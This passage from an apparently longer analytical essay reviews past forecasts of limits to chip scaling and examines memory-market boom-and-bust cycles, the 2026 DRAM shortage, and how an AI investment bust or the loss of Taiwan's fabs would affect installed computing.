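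### The predictions of 2015 and 2016

The roadmap's final edition, published in 2016, forecast that shrinking the transistors in processors would become uneconomical after 2021. Gates would stay at about 10 nm, and manufacturers would build transistors in vertical layers instead. Moore had said in 2015 that Moore's law would probably end within the next decade or so. Intel had planned to introduce 10 nm chips in about 2016 but didn't make them in large numbers until 2019.

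Density stopped doubling every two years, on-chip memory cells stopped shrinking, and leading-edge transistors stopped getting cheaper, all at about the predicted time. The roadmap's economic reasoning was therefore sound.

But shrinking continued after 2021. TSMC began producing 3 nm chips in 2022 and 2 nm chips in 2025. Gates never got as short as 10 nm, so most of the gains came from packing the other parts of the circuit closer together. Manufacturers now stack memory cells and whole chips, but they don't yet mass-produce processors with several layers of transistors built on one wafer.

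Intel's delays were a poor guide to the whole industry, because TSMC overtook Intel. People also disagreed about what would count as an end. In September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Moore's law was dead, while Gelsinger, by then Intel's chief executive, said it was not, according to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*. The evidence supported Huang if progress was measured by cost per transistor, but Gelsinger if it was measured by the number of transistors in a package.

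### Why some limits held and others did not

The failed predictions treated things engineers could change as if they were fixed. Hoeneisen and Mead assumed that the transistor's insulator and flat shape would not change, and the lithography experts assumed the same of the aperture and the required depth of focus. Their equations were correct, but some of the numbers in them came from the equipment and habits of the time. Henderson found that these assumptions had become so familiar that experts no longer noticed them. Many of the improvements also came from outside the technology the forecasters were studying. For example, chipmakers began polishing each layer of a chip flat, which made a shallow depth of focus less of a problem.

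Heat threatened chips more than once, and having a substitute technology made a difference. Hoeneisen and Mead calculated that the simplest circuits of 1972 would give off 2,000 watts per square centimetre if packed with the smallest transistors at 2 volts. Circuits in which the two transistors of a switch never conduct at the same time, as in CMOS chips, would give off 0.71 watts at 10 megahertz. Manufacturers adopted CMOS in the 1980s. Hot Chips' *Facing the Hot Chip Challenge (Again)*, a later industry presentation, quotes an old claim that power barriers had left CMOS as the only option.

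In 2004 the industry had no comparable technology to replace CMOS, and neither lower voltages nor stronger cooling was practical in an ordinary computer. AI chips now use 1,800 watts because data centres can pay for liquid cooling, so the limit in 2004 was partly a matter of cost.

This explanation is easier to apply in hindsight, because experts in 1977 also believed they had no substitute for a shorter wavelength. A forecaster can still ask where each number in the calculation comes from, since that affects how hard it is to change. The aperture of 0.167 came from a customer's requirement and one type of machine. The leakage that stopped voltages from falling is much harder to change, because it depends on temperature and affects every conventional transistor.

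### Two biases in the record

People remember failed predictions better than successful ones. Optical lithography became a famous story because it lasted unexpectedly long, which is also why Henderson studied it. Few people mention the forecast in *VLSI Device Trends and Limitations* (1988), a Bell Labs article that extrapolated a 13 percent yearly reduction in feature size to reach 0.1 µm (100 nm) around 2000. The industry went from 130 nm in 2001 to 90 nm by 2004, so the forecast was right to within a few years. Forecasts that underestimated growth also get less attention. Burg and Ausubel mention that in 1964 Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments greatly underestimated how many logic gates the industry would make a decade later.

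A warning can also prompt the work that keeps it from coming true. Moore recalled in 2005 that an Intel engineer had plotted the power density of future chips against that of a nuclear reactor and the Sun's surface, and that the company acted because of the chart. The roadmap's red bricks had a similar purpose, which was to show suppliers and governments where to spend research money. The engineer James Meindl told SpaceNews that the wall of red bricks looked serious even five years ahead, but that the industry had always depended on inventions nobody could predict.

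Predictions of a limit can also be self-fulfilling. If IBM's billion dollars had produced a good X-ray machine by 1985, chipmakers would have stopped improving optical lenses, and 1.44 µm would now look like a correctly predicted physical limit. Some of the limits that seem to have held may have done so because people stopped trying to pass them.

### A base rate

The next table counts each subject once, so the five failed forecasts about lithography don't dominate. It includes Moore's 1975 estimate that circuit cleverness could add at most another factor of four, but leaves out predictions made by curve fitting.

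| Predicted limit | Result |
|---|---|
| Transistor channels, 1972 | Too early |
| Optical lithography, 1977 to the 1990s | Too early |
| Insulator thickness, Moore's early estimate | Too early |
| Wafer width, Moore's early estimate | Too early |
| Disk density with the older recording method, 1997 | Too early |
| Circuit cleverness, 1975 | Right |
| Chip sales as a share of the world economy, 1995 | Right so far |
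| Heat, 1997–2001 | Right |
| Disk density with upright recording, 2000 | Roughly right |
| Transistor shrinking after 2021, from 2016 | Progress slowed but didn't stop |

Four of the ten predictions were right. Even if the ten were a random sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. The sample isn't random, because people recorded most of these predictions for being memorable. We can therefore reject the claim that such predictions are always wrong, but we can't estimate their success rate precisely.

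Computing speed per dollar kept growing after each of the four correct predictions. When the gains from clever design ran out, manufacturers could still make features smaller and chips larger, and when clock speeds stalled, they could still add more and cheaper transistors. This is a weaker precedent for the 2020s, because improvements in density, on-chip memory and cost per transistor all slowed at about the same time.

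## Does scarcity bring a slowdown, a price cycle or a collapse?

Chip markets have been through many shortages and gluts, so their history is a test of the oscillation and collapse models. Memory chips provide the clearest cases because different makers' products are nearly interchangeable, so changes in supply and demand quickly affect the price.

### How the memory cycle works

*Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) attributes the memory industry's booms and busts to the years it takes to build a factory, the same delay that can make the industry overshoot. Several companies use the profits from a shortage to build factories at the same time, and prices fall when the factories open.

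Output often keeps growing after that. The factory is already paid for, so its owner is better off running it than closing it as long as the price covers wages, materials and power. Engineers also keep improving the manufacturing process. Samsung's newest process gets about 70 percent more bits from each wafer than an earlier one. Eventually the makers cut investment, which leads to the next shortage.

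In the early 1990s, Windows raised the memory in a typical PC from 1–2 megabytes to 4–8. Leading memory makers' gross margins rose well above 50 percent, and in 1995 and 1996 chipmakers announced about 50 new factories. Memory prices then fell by more than 60 percent. Repeated busts have since reduced the number of significant DRAM makers from about 20 to three or four.

### The size and timing of past busts

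The table shows four downturns in worldwide sales of all chips, based on the industry's own statistics.

| Year | Fall in chip sales | Year in which sales passed their earlier peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 17% | 1986 |
| 2001 | 32% | 2004 |
| 2009 | 9% | 2010 |
| 2023 | 8% | 2024 |

Memory sales fall further in downturns than chip sales overall. DRAM sales dropped by about 60 percent in 2001. Spending on factory equipment is also more volatile than chip sales. TechInsights, a research firm, puts the average downturn since 1963 at 8 percent for chips and 21 percent for equipment. A chipmaker that replaces 10 percent of its machines each year and buys another 10 percent to grow will halve its orders for machines if its sales merely stop growing.

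TechInsights counted 13 downturns in the six decades after 1963, or one every 4.5 years on average. The count includes some periods in which growth only slowed. Hutcheson's *Cyclical History of the Semiconductor Industry* (2026) counts 14, with the same average. *The Digital-Energy Recomposition of the Kitchin Cycle* (2026) describes an investment cycle of four to five years.

That cycle is too short for Hutchinson's delayed logistic equation, in which a full cycle takes about four delays. If factories took three years to build, the cycle would last about 12 years. A simpler model, in which each round's prices determine the next round's output, has a cycle of two delays, so it would fit if the delay were a little over two years. But the real timing is irregular: annual chip sales fell in 1985, didn't fall again until 1996, and then fell in 1998 and 2001. Delay makes the industry prone to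 busts, but recessions and new products largely determine when the busts happen.

### What caused the 2026 memory shortage

The current shortage began partly as an ordinary recovery from the glut of 2023. Hutcheson (2025), in *DRAM Super-Cycle?*, called it in some ways a classic reversal. DRAM makers had invested cautiously, and by late 2025 their inventories were almost gone.

AI then raised demand in two ways. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked and packaged beside the processor and takes up more wafer area per bit than ordinary DRAM. Each wafer used for HBM therefore displaces more bits of ordinary memory than it yields of HBM. Cloud companies also began buying far more ordinary memory, because AI agents run much of their work on general-purpose processors. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Le chiffre d'affaires mondial de la DRAM bondit de 369 %* (2026), AI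 data centres used to have four GPUs for every general-purpose processor and now have two. In Nvidia's newest racks, each general-purpose processor has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, almost three times as much as in the previous generation.

Better technology could do little to relieve the shortage. Patel and colleagues estimate that DRAM density has only doubled in the past decade, whereas at its fastest it grew roughly 100-fold per decade. Makers therefore need more factory space to increase supply substantially. eeNews Europe reports that SK hynix, one of the three largest makers, brought forward the opening of its first cleanroom at Yongin in South Korea, but only to February 2027.

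The research firm TrendForce recorded how quickly revenue rose.

| Quarter | DRAM revenue | Growth from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $41.4 billion | 30.9% |
| Q4 2025 | $53.6 billion | 29.4% |
| Q1 2026 | $97.0 billion | 81.0% |
| Q2 2026 | $154.7 billion | 59.5% |
| Q3 2026 | $192.6 billion | 24.5% |

The 2025 starting point comes from TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025). Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 93 to 98 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM prices surge* (2026). TrendForce expected a further rise of 58 to 63 percent in the second quarter. Together, these increases would roughly triple the price in six months.

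The boom was larger than most forecasters expected. In February, *Memory's $200B Inflection* (Bajarin, 2026) forecast 2026 sales of $550–570 billion for all types of memory. DRAM alone brought in $444 billion in the first nine months of the year. At the third quarter's pace, annual DRAM sales would equal about 0.6 percent of world output, the same share as sales of all chips in 2024.

### From revenue to price

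Another research firm, Counterpoint, found that DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369 percent higher than a year earlier. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* sets this beside a rise of only about 4 percent in shipments, measured in bits. If both changes covered the same period, average revenue per bit would have risen to

4.69 / 1.04 = 4.5 times its earlier level

But the two changes cover different periods. TMTPost's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026) reports that shipments grew by 4 percent from the previous quarter, not the previous year. Shipments probably grew more over the full year, which would make the true multiple lower than 4.5. For flash memory, Choi's *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (2026) gives yearly changes in both revenue and shipments. Revenue rose about 400 percent and shipments 14 percent, so revenue per bit was 5 / 1.14 = 4.4 times as high as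 a year earlier. If DRAM shipments also grew by 14 percent, DRAM revenue per bit was 4.1 times as high.

The corrected figure is still an average across products, and buyers of different products faced very different increases. HBM revenue almost doubled in a year, while revenue from DDR, the standard memory in PCs and servers, grew sixfold. A shift towards more expensive products can also raise average revenue per bit even if no price changes. The price of a single product avoids this problem. TechRadar reports that the contract price of a standard 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose 5.5-fold, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

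Counterpoint's average price of $1.90 per gigabit is about $15 per gigabyte. The shortage has raised memory prices to roughly what consumers paid in 2010, reversing about 16 years of price declines for buyers.

### What gave way

Phone and PC shipments fell first, by about 20 percent. The memory in a phone with 8 gigabytes would cost about $122 at Counterpoint's average price, compared with $13 to $19 at the earlier price of 20 to 30 cents per gigabit. Few makers of cheap phones can absorb that difference. Samsung's phone and network division lost money in the third quarter, while the company as a whole made a record operating profit of about $80 billion.

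Data centres could afford the memory. The 1.5 terabytes attached to one of Nvidia's processors would cost about $23,000 at the same average price, but that processor works with two GPUs that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. So the shortage slowed sales of consumer devices much more than the growth of AI computing.

Memory has prices to ration it in a shortage, an important difference from the lichen that the reindeer ate on St Matthew Island. The shortage fits Julian Simon's argument about scarcity, because high prices led the buyers who value memory least to use less of it and attracted new suppliers. *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026) reports that the Chinese maker CXMT raised its share of DRAM revenue from 5 to 9 percent in a year and had a gross margin of almost 90 percent. Smaller Taiwanese makers are selling the older types of memory that the largest companies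 are giving up.

### Whether contracts can prevent the next bust

The largest buyers have responded by signing long-term contracts. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) describes contracts that last three to five years. Price ceilings in such contracts cover nearly half the volume customers buy, according to *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (Evertiq, 2026). Partly for that reason, TrendForce expects prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by only 10 to 15 percent in the fourth quarter.

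Contracts could dampen the cycle by letting makers respond before a glut arrives. A company that knows its customers' orders for 2029 can avoid building an unneeded factory.

But orders can exaggerate demand. Patel and colleagues recount that many customers placed double or triple orders during the pandemic to make sure they got enough, and makers couldn't tell real demand from panic buying. A price ceiling also protects only the buyer. In a glut, the seller needs a guaranteed minimum price or quantity, and a customer that can still pay.

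Counterpoint expects capacity to stay tight until 2028. The Next Web's *The AI boom broke the memory market* expects the shortage to last as long and warns that the bust afterwards could be brutal. According to TechRadar, almost nobody in the supply chain forecasts an earlier fall, but past memory booms usually turned within one or two years. Samsung plans to spend more than 110 trillion won, or about $80 billion, on factories and research in 2026, and earlier gluts began with investment on this scale.

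### Whether busts slowed the technology

The bust of 2001 was the deepest of the four in the table, but it did not visibly slow the growth in transistor counts. The count in Intel's processors doubled every 2.0 years between the Pentium of 1993 (3.1 million transistors) and the Pentium 4 of November 2000 (42 million), and every 1.9 years between the Pentium 4 and the Core i7 of November 2008 (731 million).

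Intel's revenue fell by 21 percent in 2001, but the company raised its capital spending from $6.7 billion to $7.3 billion. A chipmaker that stops developing its next process risks losing customers when demand returns, so the strongest companies have a reason to keep investing through a bust. The clearest slowdowns in capability came outside the busts. Heat stalled clock speeds during the recovery after 2001, and the combined speed of the TOP500 supercomputers kept doubling every 14 months through the downturns of 2001 and 2009.

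Chip sales grew by about 14 percent a year between the peaks of 1984 and 2000, but by about 5 percent a year from 2000 to 2024. Moore had expected such a slowdown because the industry was growing faster than the economy, so the bust may have marked the start of the slowdown without causing it.

Busts can still affect technology indirectly by eliminating companies. With only three large DRAM makers left, each can be more cautious about building factories, which probably made the present shortage worse. But the remaining makers still knew how to make memory and could hire engineers from the companies that failed, so the busts didn't lower the industry's ceiling.

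### An investment bust in AI

A collapse in AI computing could begin with its financing. Reuters reported in November 2026, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. That exceeds spending on AI chips, which was running at $240 billion a year at the end of 2025, although the bonds also pay for buildings and power. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip seller invests in a customer that uses the money to buy its chips. Telecom equipment makers similarly lent heavily to their own customers before the 2001 bust.

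Roman and Bertolotti show how such a boom could fail without an outside shock. In their model of a business cycle, the market settles down when the investment rate is moderate, but swings between boom and bust indefinitely when the rate exceeds a critical value. Applying this to AI would require estimating how strongly companies' investment responds to unmet demand, which is hard to measure during a single boom.

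A fall in investment would take years to reduce the amount of computing in use, as in the earlier example where purchases stopped completely. The next table shows what happens if purchases, measured in computing speed, instead drop suddenly to a lower level and stay there. As before, installed computing had been tripling every year and each chip lasts five years.

| Yearly purchases, relative to the peak year | Installed computing after 1 year, relative to the start | After 3 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
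|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 133% | 190% | 201% | 167% |
| 30% | 119% | 150% | 147% | 100% |
| 10% | 106% | 109% | 94% | 33% |

Purchases could fall by 70 percent and stay there for five years, and there would still be at least as much computing in use as at the start. Spending could fall further, because each dollar would probably buy more. If computing per dollar kept improving by 49 percent a year, spending could fall by 92 percent with the same result. For comparison, chip sales fell by 32 percent in 2001 and passed their old peak three years later.

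Bankruptcies would do little to change this, because new owners would have good reason to keep the chips running. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.5 kilowatts, so its electricity costs 12 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if the rent fell 90 percent from its March 2026 level of $2.35 an hour, it would still cover the electricity. Telecom companies that went bankrupt after 2001 likewise left behind fibre-optic cables, which later owners used cheaply.

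An investment bust would therefore interrupt the rapid growth of AI computing, perhaps for several years, but would probably not reverse it. Investors and the companies that make chips and equipment would suffer most.

### The loss of a key producer

The sudden loss of Taiwan's factories, through war, blockade or a severe earthquake, could do more lasting harm. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that in 2019 Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processors. TSMC has since begun production in Arizona and said in 2025 that the site would eventually have about 30 percent of the company's capacity at 2 nm and below. For now, TSMC makes its 2 nm chips in Taiwan.

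A loss of supply would not be an overshoot, since it could happen even if supply matched demand. The closest biological comparison is the exceptional winter that Miller and colleagues blamed for the reindeer crash. A brief loss usually causes a price spike. Floods in Thailand in 2011 cut the world's output of hard disks by almost 30 percent in one quarter, and prices jumped, but production had largely recovered by mid-2012.

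Chip factories would take much longer to replace. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there only in late 2024, even though it was an experienced company and its suppliers were intact. After a disaster in Taiwan, every chipmaker would want machines at once, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the ones that print with extreme ultraviolet light. Some of the knowledge would survive at TSMC's foreign sites, its suppliers and its rivals, but many of TSMC's most experienced engineers work in Taiwan.

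If the world lost 90 percent of its supply of new AI chips, installed computing would still be slightly above its starting level after three years but two thirds below it after five (last row of the table). The first replacement factories might open at about the time the decline began. Owners could delay the decline by keeping old chips in service, which higher rents for GPUs from 2020 to 2023 already encourage.
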